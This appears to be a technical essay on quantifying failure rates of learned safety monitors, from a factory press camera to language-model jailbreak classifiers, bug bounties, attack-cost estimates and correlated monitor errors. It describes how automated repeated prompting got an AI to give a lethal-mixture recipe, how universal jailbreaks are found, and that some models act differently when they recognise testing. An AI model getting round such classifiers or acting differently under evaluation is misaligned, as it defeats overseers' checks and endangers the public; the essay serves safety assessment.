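The fitters who kneel to clear scrap are hard for the press monitor to detect, but they don't kneel for that reason. A PFD assumes that no demand is chosen because the monitor is likely to miss it. Tests estimate the sum Σ F(x) · Pr(x) for one fixed operational profile Pr. An attacker looks for a demand that the monitor misses, so that F(x) = 1, and then makes only that one. This raises the sum to 1, even if that demand would otherwise have occurred once in a billion demands.

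### Searching for a miss

Suppose the classifier that guards a language model misses 0.2% of a random sample of dangerous requests. If someone makes 1,000 independent attempts, the probability that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86.

A classifier with a hundredth of that miss rate would reduce this to about 2%, but 100,000 attempts, which software can make, would bring it back to 86%. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes researchers who asked an AI system how to make a lethal mixture. When it refused, they used a program to send it thousands of questions and prompts, and it eventually gave them a recipe.

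Real attempts are not independent. If the 1,000 attempts are variations on ten ideas, and all the variations on an idea succeed or fail together, the probability that at least one succeeds is only 2%. But someone who learns from each refusal will do better than random sampling. The true probability could therefore be higher or lower than 86%, but the figure shows how little protection a small miss rate per attempt gives against someone who can keep trying.

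After the first success, the attacker may publish the request that worked. If a share s of later dangerous requests copy it, the miss rate becomes

s + (1 − s) × 0.002.

With s = 1%, the rate is 0.012, six times the original. If half of the dangerous requests copy it, the classifier misses about half of them until the provider repairs it. The developers' test results would still be correct for the requests they tested.

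### Stickers and cameras

Clause 8.5 of ISO/IEC TR 5469 distinguishes two kinds of malicious input. One breaks the software itself, for example by overflowing its memory. The other, an adversarial input, leaves the software running normally but makes the model compute a wrong answer. An attacker's changes to an image can be too small for a person to notice. The effects of random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, but the attacker chooses changes that all push the model's score in the same direction.

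An attacker can manipulate the monitor's inputs without access to the camera's data. Researchers have made a model's output badly wrong by putting printed stickers on objects, so even a camera wired directly to a local computer is vulnerable.

ISO/IEC recommends analyzing who might attack and who might get hurt, and allows developers to omit protection in some cases if these are the same people. A fitter who covers the lens of the press's camera to avoid a stop is not such a case, because the next shift is also in danger.

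For the press, an attack raises the PFD modestly. If someone has disabled the camera in one in 1,000 real intrusions, a PFD of 0.002 rises to about 0.003. The owner can lower the added risk with a locked housing and an automatic lens check. Most people who get past the fence would want the monitor to see them, whereas many people who make dangerous requests to a language model want its classifier to fail.

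ISO/IEC says developers can defend a model by training it on adversarial inputs, cleaning the input before the model receives it, altering the input at random, or combining several models. But attackers have defeated examples of the last three. ISO/IEC therefore wants developers who rely on random alterations to test them against attacks that take the randomness into account. It also warns that resistance to attack can conflict with functional safety. For example, a monitor trained to ignore small, odd patterns might also ignore a hand at the edge of the image.

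### A guarantee for small changes

A few defences come with a mathematical proof. One is randomized smoothing, for which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved a guarantee in 2019. The monitor makes many copies of each camera image, adds random noise to every pixel in each copy, and takes the model's majority answer.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and suppose the model answers "person" for a share q of all possible noisy copies. An attacker now alters the original image. The size of the alteration, |δ|, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. If |δ| is small compared with σ, the noisy copies of the altered image largely overlap with those of the original, so the share of "person" answers can't fall far. In the worst case it falls to

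Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − |δ|/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. "Person" keeps its majority as long as this is above ½, which means

|δ| < σ · Φ⁻¹(q).

Suppose the model answers "person" for all of 299 noisy copies. The formula for a test without a miss then gives q ≥ 0.99 at 95% confidence. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so if black is 0, white is 1 and σ is 0.25, the guarantee covers every alteration smaller than 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58.

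That is a very small alteration. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so an attacker who spread the change evenly could alter each value by only 0.0015, less than half a step on the usual 256-step brightness scale. Turning one black pixel white is an alteration of √3, or 1.73, which exceeds the limit. A sticker that covers 100 pixels can produce an alteration of 17, so the guarantee offers no protection against stickers.

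The guarantee also covers only whether the answer stays the same, not whether it is right. If the model mistakes a kneeling man for a heap of scrap, randomized smoothing can guarantee that it will keep doing so under small alterations. The method also requires a lot of computation, since at ten frames a second the monitor has to evaluate about 3,000 noisy copies every second.

Among the measures of resistance to attack, this one comes closest to a PFD. An assessor can take images from the operational profile and count an image as a failure if the monitor gets it wrong or if the guarantee for it is smaller than some limit r. The share of failures then estimates an upper limit on

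Σ Pr(x) · max F(x + δ), where |δ| ≤ r.

People still enter the press by chance, and the attacker can only alter the images slightly. The result is a rate per image, so the problems of converting image errors into missed intrusions remain.

For a language model, a limit on the size of the change is much less useful. One added word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and an attacker can rewrite the whole request.

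### The worst case in a game

Game theory offers another definition of a failure rate under attack. The defender chooses a defence, the attacker chooses the best attack against it, and the defender looks for the choice that keeps the attacker's success rate as low as possible. Suppose a provider has two classifiers but can afford to run only one on each exchange, and attackers have two techniques:

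| | Missed with technique 1 | Missed with technique 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 40% | 1% |
| Classifier B | 1% | 40% |

A test with equal numbers of both techniques gives either classifier a miss rate of 20.5%. But if the provider always uses A, attackers will choose technique 1 and succeed 40% of the time. If the provider picks a classifier at random for each exchange, both techniques succeed 20.5% of the time, and no other way of choosing between the classifiers gives a lower worst-case rate.

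That figure applies to one attempt. An attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 90% chance of at least one success, so the game must also specify the number of attempts. The result also no longer holds if someone invents a third technique. Nobody can list every technique for a system that accepts any text, so in practice the worst case is only the worst of the attacks the testers thought of. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute warned in November 2026 that the choice of attack policy can make evaluations of monitors misleading.

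### Paying people to defeat a classifier

Anthropic has tested its classifiers by paying outsiders to attack them. The outsiders looked for universal jailbreaks, techniques that get past a model's safeguards on nearly all questions in a dangerous field. The company focuses on these because a non-expert trying to build a weapon would need reliable answers to many questions.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports the first test, in which participants received ten questions about weapons and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype they attacked had a threshold that no company could keep, because it refused about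 44% of ordinary traffic.

One report looked like a complete success at first, but the cause was a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending text to the user for up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) after the classifier raised the alarm. Testing only the classifier would have missed this fault, just as testing only the press's network would miss a broken connection to the motor.

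Anthropic then opened a protected model to the public for a week in February 2025. It counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 interactions and about 3,700 hours of effort. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a technique that Anthropic judged universal.

One universal jailbreak in 300,000 interactions is a rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁶. This rate describes how hard the jailbreak was to find, but it is useless as a miss rate once someone has found it, because that person could use the jailbreak to get detailed answers to all eight questions.

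The demonstration was in some ways easier for attackers than a real attack would be. An automatic grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to find out. The company also did not fix anything during the week.

In a separate test, the team ran 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Only the prompts that succeed without the classifiers count as demands, so the miss rate is 4.4/86, or about 5%. This figure has the form of a PFD, but its Pr is the mixture of prompts the developers chose to generate.

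A miss on one question is also much less serious than a universal jailbreak. The first paper on the classifiers includes a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each step of a weapons process. If there are ten steps and they are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers for all of them is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The paper presents this only as an illustration. A universal jailbreak removes the independence, since a technique that works for one step will probably work for the next.

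### The later classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues used a similar bounty to compare four generations of the system. They counted a technique as high-risk if it got more than five of eight questions answered with at least half the detail of an unprotected model:

| System | Attempts | High-risk techniques found | Per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
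| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Finished system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

These counts are too small to establish how much the finished system improved on the first. It appears almost four times as resistant, but if the two were equally good, chance alone would leave the finished system with at most one of the two systems' 14 high-risk techniques about 15% of the time. The researchers also changed the questions and the payments before testing the two-stage system, and the systems did not all protect the same language model. An improvement is still plausible, since the newer classifiers can judge a reply together with the request.

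The participants spent about 1,736 hours on the finished system without finding a universal jailbreak. If discoveries come at a constant average rate, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of one in about 580 hours of similar effort. At that upper bound, ten such people working full time for two weeks would have a 75% chance of finding one.

The words "similar effort" matter because experts outside the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, using substantial effort and automated tools, although no participant in the bounty did. An assessor ordinarily has to show that the demands in the test resemble real ones, but when attackers choose the inputs, the assessor has to show that the testers are at least as skilled, well equipped and persistent as the real attackers.

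### Measuring hours and dollars

Since a determined attacker will probably succeed eventually, some evaluators measure how much work the first success takes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. In the first, an expert needed 10 minutes and a publicly known weakness to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. Finding one in the second took more than 7 hours and required a new technique.

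This is an increase of about 40 times, but it compares only two systems and is weak evidence about others. The institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. The effort required also differs greatly within one model. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. An effort figure therefore has to be reported with the kind of request as well as the model.

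Money is easier to compare than expert hours. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a program that recombines known attack techniques, and estimates what an attacker would have to spend running it to find a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find one that worked in every field tested, and $24 was enough for cyberattacks alone. Finding one for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The testers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimate that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

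These figures help a provider judge which attackers a safeguard can deter. A cost of $14,000 will stop most people who are merely curious, but not a well-funded criminal group. FAR.AI notes that its prices are based on an attacker who makes little effort, and that for some models expert knowledge increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold.

The figures can also go out of date without any change to the model, as attack methods improve. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. Developers also use automated searches, and OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours looking for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. That search used far more resources than any bounty, but its thoroughness depends on the search program, which may miss an idea that a person would try.

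People also disagree about what counts as a failure. SecurityWeek reported that when someone claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 in 2026, Anthropic disputed the claim. Anthropic has since drafted a 0-to-4 severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The grade depends on how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how hard it is to find.

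Such a scale helps a provider decide what to repair first, but its grades are not probabilities. A grade can also change while the model stays the same. In the company's example, a jailbreak lets a model find a famous software flaw. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have been serious then. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak gets a grade of 0.

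None of these measures is a PFD, because none includes how often real attackers try, how capable they are, or how long a successful technique stays usable. A system that takes an expert 7 hours to break might fail once a year or every day, depending on how many experts want to break it.

### What the standards leave to each other

The 2025 draft of IEC 61508 Part 1 requires developers to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions in the hazard analysis. For the press, the list of hazards would have to include a covered lens and clothing chosen to fool the camera. Precautions against such actions are outside the standard's scope. If a security assessment finds a reasonably foreseeable threat, developers must take protective measures throughout the system's life. IEC refers them to other documents for those measures, mainly the IEC 62443 series on industrial control system security.

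IEC 62443 grades protection by the attacker it has to withstand. Security level 1 covers casual or accidental violations. Level 2 covers deliberate attacks with simple means and few resources. Level 3 covers sophisticated attacks by people with moderate resources who know industrial control systems. Level 4 covers sophisticated attacks by people with the same knowledge, extensive resources and strong motivation. No level corresponds to a failure probability, and a function that needs SIL 2 does not automatically need security level 2.

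Grading by attacker suits the subject better than a PFD because it resembles the measures in hours and dollars. But clause 8.5 of ISO/IEC TR 5469 cites IEC 62443 only for attacks that break the software. It calls existing standards for non-AI systems "not sufficient" for inputs that make the model compute a wrong answer.

Following all these references therefore gives a supplier little help against the clothing that fools the camera. IEC 61508 requires the supplier to list the threat. IEC 62443 helps protect the network and the stored weights, but the clothing attacks neither. TR 5469 describes possible defences but, as a technical report, sets no requirements.

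The first step is also harder for a language model than for a press. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) calls the frameworks for anticipating misuse immature, especially for systems whose abilities depend on how a request is worded and which tools are connected. Khlaaf would treat threats as one type of hazard within a safety assessment, which is compatible with IEC's approach, but says the usual methods of scoring them are subjective. Multiplying such a score by a measured miss rate would produce a number that looks more objective than it is.

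### A rate with conditions attached

A provider could still state a failure rate that holds when it limits access, caps the number of attempts and makes repairs quickly. One argument for this is that the provider can see failed attacks. An attacker who makes hundreds of attempts will usually trigger hundreds of refusals before succeeding, which gives the provider a chance to close the account.

If the provider closes an account after 20 attempts, an attacker facing a miss rate of 0.002 has a 3.9% chance of success per account, rather than 86%. With 100 accounts, the attacker's chance rises to 98%. The limit works only if new accounts are hard to get, for example because the provider checks identities.

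Fast repair limits how long others can copy a successful attack. Suppose a provider receives N dangerous requests a month from people without a working jailbreak and misses a share p of them. Attackers spend H hours a month searching, and find a universal jailbreak once every T hours. Each one works for d days, and people use it for r requests a day. The average number of misses in a month is then

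N × p + (H/T) × d × r.

With N = 10,000 and p = 0.002, the first term is 20. Let T be 580 hours, the limit supported by the bounty, and assume that H is 1,000 hours and r is 20 requests a day:

| Time to repair | Misses per month | Share of dangerous requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 54 | 0.5% |
| 3 days | 123 | 1.2% |
| 30 days | 1,054 | 10% |

Here, shortening the repair from 30 days to one prevents far more misses than halving p, which would prevent only ten a month. A provider can also measure how fast it responds. Khlaaf notes that in computer security, red teaming means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation detects it and responds, whereas AI developers mostly use the term for probing a model for harmful outputs. A company could hire attackers without telling its monitoring staff, then time how long the staff take to find and fix the attackers' jailbreak.

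Several of the assumptions are weak. An attacker who keeps a jailbreak secret may use it for months, in which case d is not the repair time the company measured. The provider doesn't know H or r. A limit on attempts applies only to the provider's own system. ISO/IEC notes that adversarial inputs often work on different models, so an attacker can search on a private copy of another model and try only the most promising inputs on the real one.

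A repaired classifier is a new classifier, with new misses and possibly a different T. OpenAI follows good practice by reproducing reported jailbreaks, correcting them and testing again, but an outside assessor may not get to check the result. According to The Decoder, the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks with GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, and the institute could not verify how well the final configuration worked.

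The monitored model can also make test results unrepresentative if it recognises that it is being tested and acts differently. The UK AI Security Institute found models doing this in a few of more than 2,700 test transcripts.

The conditions fail completely for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Users can switch off a separate classifier, make unlimited attempts in private, and keep using the old version after the developer has repaired it.

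For a hosted model, the conditional rate is worth calculating as an internal target, because it shows which improvements would prevent the most misses, but it is much less useful for deciding whether the risk is tolerable. At the press, twice as many missed stops cause roughly twice as much harm, so an average is informative. With weapons, one capable person with a working jailbreak may cause almost all the harm. In the example, attackers find an average of 1.7 universal jailbreaks a month, so the chance that they find at least one in a given month is 82%, however quickly the provider fixes each one.

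## Can several protective layers reach a target that the monitor cannot?

An attacker who gets past one classifier may fail at the next, and an intruder the camera misses may still step on a pressure mat that stops the press. If two layers fail independently, their failure probabilities multiply. Two layers with a PFD of 0.01 each would then both miss a demand with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

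Assessors like this arithmetic because modest claims take fewer tests to support. To meet the press's target of 0.002, each of two independent layers needs a PFD of only about 0.045. Showing this for one layer at 97.5% confidence takes 81 staged intrusions without a miss, so 162 are enough for both layers at 95%. A single monitor needs 1,497 for the same target and confidence. This saving can disappear if the layers are not independent.

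### Failures with a shared cause

A common-cause failure is the failure of several layers for one shared reason. The camera and the mat may send their stop signals through the same relay, or a technician may have installed both from the same faulty drawing. Engineers usually allow for this with the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of each layer's failures also disables the other layer. For two layers with a PFD of p each,

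system PFD = βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p = 0.01 and β = 10%, this is 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0011, about eleven times the figure for independent layers. Nearly all of it comes from the first term, so a third layer exposed to the same shared causes would lower the total only to 0.0010.

*A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) gives 0.01 to 0.3 as the typical range of β in hardware analysis. Over that range, the combined PFD of the two layers runs from 0.0002 to 0.003, and it meets the press's target only if β is below about 0.19. When the layers are programs or trained models, someone has to find out how often they fail together.

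### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers once hoped that if separate teams wrote versions of the same program and the versions voted, their failures would be independent. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program.

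Of the 27 versions, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. If the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight versions failed.

In one shared fault, some programmers checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of 0 degrees, but forgot 180. This made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times. If the two had failed independently at those rates, they would have failed together on about 0.01 inputs in a million, but the first failed on all 37 inputs where the second did. Knight and Leveson saw no ambiguity in the specification that could explain such faults.

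*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers. Forty-eight programs passed the entry test, and two or more of them failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected. Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 of the million inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three.

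That average combines two very different outcomes. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed, so the other 5,452 must have averaged about 416 failures each, slightly more than a single program. Voting either removed the observed failures or did almost nothing, depending on whether at least two of the three programs had the same fault, so an owner who buys one group cannot rely on the average.

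### Why some demands defeat everyone

In 1985 Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee explained why programs that people write independently need not fail independently. Some demands are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly developed monitor misses demand x. Two monitors from separate teams both miss it with probability θ(x)². Averaged over the operational profile, this gives

P(both miss) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

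where E[θ] is the average monitor's PFD. The product of the two PFDs is right only if the variance is zero, which means that every demand is equally hard.

Suppose 1% of the intruders at the press kneel, and a typical person detector misses 90% of them but only 0.1% of everyone else. Its PFD is about 0.01. Two such detectors both miss with probability

0.01 × 0.9² + 0.99 × 0.001² ≈ 0.0081,

which is 81 times the product. The second detector removes only about a fifth of the misses.

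For layers of different kinds, *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives the general formula PFD_A × PFD_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B) for the combined PFD. The covariance can be negative, in which case the pair fails less often than independent layers would. Suppose the second layer is a mat that detects kneeling people as well as anyone else, but misses 90% of those who climb onto the machine's frame, who make up a different 1% of demands. Its PFD is also 0.01, yet the two layers together miss only about 0.00002 of demands. Engineers should therefore look for a second layer that tends to fail on different demands, and a device that works on another physical principle is more likely to do so than another network.

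### Models that make the same mistakes

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often monitors for AI agents miss the same actions. The monitors judged actions such as deleting a database, including 560 that they should have blocked. Two language models from one company each missed 10.5% of those 560. If their misses had been independent, both models would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases, but they did so in 5.2%. In the beta-factor model, this corresponds to a β of about 0.46, well above the usual range for hardware. Using models from different companies reduced the shared misses only slightly.

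Pairing a language model with a list of 174 fixed text patterns worked better. The list alone missed 13.4% of the actions, but only 1.3% got past both the list and one of the language models, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Yang does not call them independent, because the figure is based on seven shared misses and no attacker tried to defeat both.

Other studies compare the answers that language models give to questions. These don't yield a β for a monitor, but they also find shared errors:

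- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices.
- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the figure was 87%. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right and the best single model 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.
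- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies. For human forecasters it is usually 0.1 to 0.3.

Better models may not solve this, because Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of their errors, even when they come from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues found the same trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Companies have since replaced the models in both studies, so the size of the effect may have changed.

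Shared errors matter most when one model checks another, because each error by the first model is then a demand on the second. Suppose each model is wrong on 10% of questions and both are wrong on 5%. The checker then misses half of the first model's errors, a PFD of 50%, even though it is right on 90% of questions. Goel and colleagues give an example of how shared errors can mislead. A large Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate. A provider should therefore test a checker on real errors made by the model it will guard, and establish the right answers without using either model.

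Object detectors have the same limit. Nagao and Machida (2026) point out in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* that no voting rule can correct an error that all the detectors make. The choice of rule only trades misses against false alarms. If either of two detectors can stop the press, the pair misses as few people as possible, but every false alarm from either detector stops the machine. If both have to agree, false alarms become rarer, but the misses nearly add up, so two detectors with a PFD of 0.01 each have a combined PFD of up to 0.02.

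Low correlation between monitors is not enough either. Under medium blur, 71% of errors got past both of Dario and colleagues' runway monitors. That is the share expected from two monitors that each miss 84% of errors independently.

### Which component has to carry the number?

Clause 10.2 of ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers several ways to build a system around an AI component, including switching away from it when something detects a problem, a supervision function that keeps behaviour within safe limits, and redundancy with diverse components. For a PFD claim, these designs differ mainly in which component needs the evidence:

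| Design | Example | What must carry the number |
|---|---|---|
| Learned monitor over conventional control | The camera stops the press | The learned monitor |
| Conventional monitor over a learned controller | A laser brakes a robot that a network steers | The laser monitor and the brakes |
| Learned monitor added to a certified device | A light curtain stops the press, and the camera can stop it earlier | The light curtain |

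The first design is the one this problem started with, and all the difficulties of estimating the camera's PFD apply to it.

The second is called runtime assurance, or a simplex architecture. A learned controller operates the system while a simple monitor checks a physical quantity, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. Before the system leaves the safe region, the monitor switches control to a simple backup, which may do no more than brake. The learned controller then determines only the demand rate. If it heads for an obstacle once in 100 hours, and the monitor and the brakes fail on one demand in 10,000, the hazard rate is 10⁻⁶ an hour. Engineers can measure a rate of once in 100 hours within weeks. After retraining the controller, they must measure that rate again and check that the monitor still handles the new situations.

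In the third design, the owner counts no risk reduction from the camera, which corresponds to usage level C in TR 5469. This is safe only if the camera can add stops but never prevent one. Suppose the owner lets the camera switch off the light curtain whenever it recognises a pallet, to avoid needless stops. The camera could then mistake a crouching man for a pallet and switch off the certified device, so the owner would need a failure rate for the learned model.

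### A complex channel and a simple one

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplication is sound. Their example is again Sizewell B, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim it has no faults. The hard-wired backup is so simple that it may have no design faults.

Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the PFD of A, and p_B the probability that B contains any fault that could make it fail. Both channels can fail on the same demand only if A fails and B has a fault. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about a faulty B, that it fails whenever A does. Then

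system PFD ≤ p_A × p_B.

The Eckhardt–Lee problem does not arise here because p_B is the probability that B contains a fault, not the rate at which B fails. Whether B contains a fault does not depend on the demand, so a demand that is hard for A does not make a fault in B more likely. The assessor's doubts about A and B can still be linked, for instance if both teams may have misunderstood the same safety requirement. Littlewood and Rushby account for this by adding a term C for shared causes. With C = 10⁻⁵, p_A = 10⁻³ and p_B = 10⁻², the system's PFD is at most about 2 × 10⁻⁵. They admit that nobody has experience in assessing p_B, and chose 10⁻² as a cautious value.

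For the press, let A be a camera with a PFD of 0.05, which 59 staged intrusions without a miss would support at 95% confidence. B is a pressure mat with a simple circuit, and the assessor sees a 1% chance that its design has a fault. Littlewood and Rushby leave out hardware breakdowns. If the mat is also out of order 0.44% of the time, the result is

0.05 × (0.01 + 0.0044) ≈ 0.0007.

That leaves about 0.0013 of the target for shared causes, such as the relay.

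But the 1% expresses the assessor's doubt about the mat's design, and the product averages over that doubt. If the design has a fault, workers at every press with that mat may be protected only by the camera, which misses one intruder in 20.

If B is a second learned monitor, adding it does not lower the bound. Nobody can plausibly claim that a person detector with known errors has no faults, so p_B is 1 and the bound is p_A, or 0.05. The second network would probably still help, but by an amount that depends on an unknown covariance. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, relax the requirement to a "quasi-perfect" channel, whose PFD is tiny rather than zero, but justifying a tiny PFD for a learned monitor is the original problem.

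### A bound that does not need independence

Bishop and Povyakalo ask what an assessor can claim from separate tests of each component without any assumption about how their failures overlap. In the worst case, two monitors miss exactly the same demands, a share q of the total. Monitor 1 then passes n₁ tests and monitor 2 passes n₂ other tests with probability (1 − q)^(n₁ + n₂), just as if one monitor had passed them all. The upper bound at confidence 1 − α is therefore

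system PFD ≤ ln(1/α) / N_min.

N_min is the total number of tests run on the least-tested set of components whose joint failure defeats the system. If either of two monitors can stop the press, the system fails only if both do, so N_min = n₁ + n₂. Reaching the target of 0.002 at 95% confidence takes 1,498 tests in total, for example 749 for each monitor, which is no fewer than one monitor would need. The figure at the start was only 162 tests because it assumed that the monitors fail independently.

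With majority voting, the bound can even be lower for identical copies than for monitors that run different software. Suppose three monitors pass 1,000 tests each. If their software differs, two of them could share a fault that the third lacks, so only 2,000 tests count and the bound is 0.0015. Three identical copies always fail together, so all 3,000 tests count and the bound is 0.001. Bishop and Povyakalo are bounding the worst case, and diverse software may still fail less often in practice.

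Confirming by experiment that two layers fail independently, so that their PFDs can be multiplied, takes as many demands as testing a single monitor with the combined target. For two layers with a PFD of 0.01 each, showing that they reach 0.0001 together takes 29,956 demands. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption for the extreme reliability that aircraft need. The press's target is much less demanding, so the assessor can test both layers together without assuming independence, by staging 1,497 intrusions and counting how often neither layer stops the press.

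### Hazards that a simple device cannot recognise

The case for simple monitors has a weakness, because people want learned monitors for hazards that simple devices cannot recognise. Yang's text patterns did very well on average but missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in areas they were not written for, such as cloud accounts. In those areas, such a layer would let through about half of what the other layer misses, even if the two failed independently.

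A simple monitor can also do exactly what its designers specified and still cause danger. Littlewood and Rushby describe a 1997 case in which a monitor on an Airbus A300 treated a roll rate above 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and really was rolling that fast. The alarm triggered a reset that blanked the cockpit displays while the pilots were trying to recover. A proof that the monitor matched its specification would not have prevented this.

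Engineers can sometimes design a protective layer to respond to a simpler condition than the hazard itself. Nothing should be inside the fence while the press is running, so the mat can stop the press without distinguishing a person from a pallet. This approach doesn't work for a car, because one that braked hard for every object near the road would be useless and might cause crashes behind it.

A protective layer can help a lot even if it covers only some intrusions. Suppose the mat catches everyone who steps on it, and 90% of intruders do. The camera then has to catch only the other 10%, and a PFD of 0.02 for that group is enough to bring the combined PFD to 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. Showing that the camera achieves this takes 149 staged intrusions, all by people who avoid the mat. The assessor also needs a fairly accurate estimate of the share who avoid it, because if the true share is 20%,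 the combined PFD doubles to 0.004.

For language models, the same division depends on what the model can do. A provider can use fixed rules to stop an agent from deleting a database or sending money, and also withhold the necessary passwords. Nobody has a simple rule that recognises dangerous chemistry in ordinary prose, where a harmful answer and a textbook answer may use the same words. A second learned classifier may catch some of what the first misses, but its contribution has to be measured on attacks that get past the first.

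## How should a claim about a learned monitor be stated and judged?

A supplier who wants to claim a PFD of 0.002 for the press monitor will have several kinds of evidence, such as results of staged intrusions, hardware failure records, and a list of ways people might get past the fence. Someone still has to explain why this evidence justifies the claim. Engineers do that in a safety case, the structured argument that UL 4600 also requires for autonomous vehicles.

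Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the first formal use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, write that other British industries followed because a committee on workplace safety found in the 1970s that detailed rules encouraged people to comply without thinking, and that many rules were out of date by the time they took effect. With a safety case, the company has to find the hazards itself, choose the precautions and argue that they are enough.

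### Building the argument with AMLAS

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe a method from the University of York for the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. It has six stages. At the end of each, the developers fill in a ready-made pattern of argument with the evidence they have produced. For the press monitor, the stages would go as follows:

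1. **Scope.** Engineers start from the hazard analysis of the whole system and decide what the learned component must achieve. The PFD of 0.002 enters here. If a pressure mat already catches 90% of intruders, the camera's requirement drops to 0.02 for the rest.
2. **Requirements.** They translate this into properties that they can measure on a model, including how well it copes with unfamiliar conditions. In one example from the guidance, a detector must identify any person present with an accuracy of at least 0.93, whatever the person's pose. Experts then review the requirements, or simulate a system that only just meets them, to check that it would be safe.
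3. **Data.** The developers specify how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced the data must be. They collect one set for training, one for tests during development and one for the final verification.
4. **Learning.** They train the model, test it on the second set and justify their choices.
5. **Verification.** They test the model against each requirement, using the data they held back.
6. **Deployment.** They install the model in the camera system and test the two together.

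If developers find a problem at any stage, they may have to return to an earlier one. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a learned pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system, follows this process and reports that it produced 34 pieces of evidence.

The data stage is useful because it makes developers state what they might otherwise take for granted. Hawkins and colleagues mention a model for predicting acute kidney failure for which 93.6% of the training data came from men. In another case, three eye specialists labelled the same images. When they settled disagreements by discussion instead of majority vote, the measured errors of an unchanged model fell by 30%.

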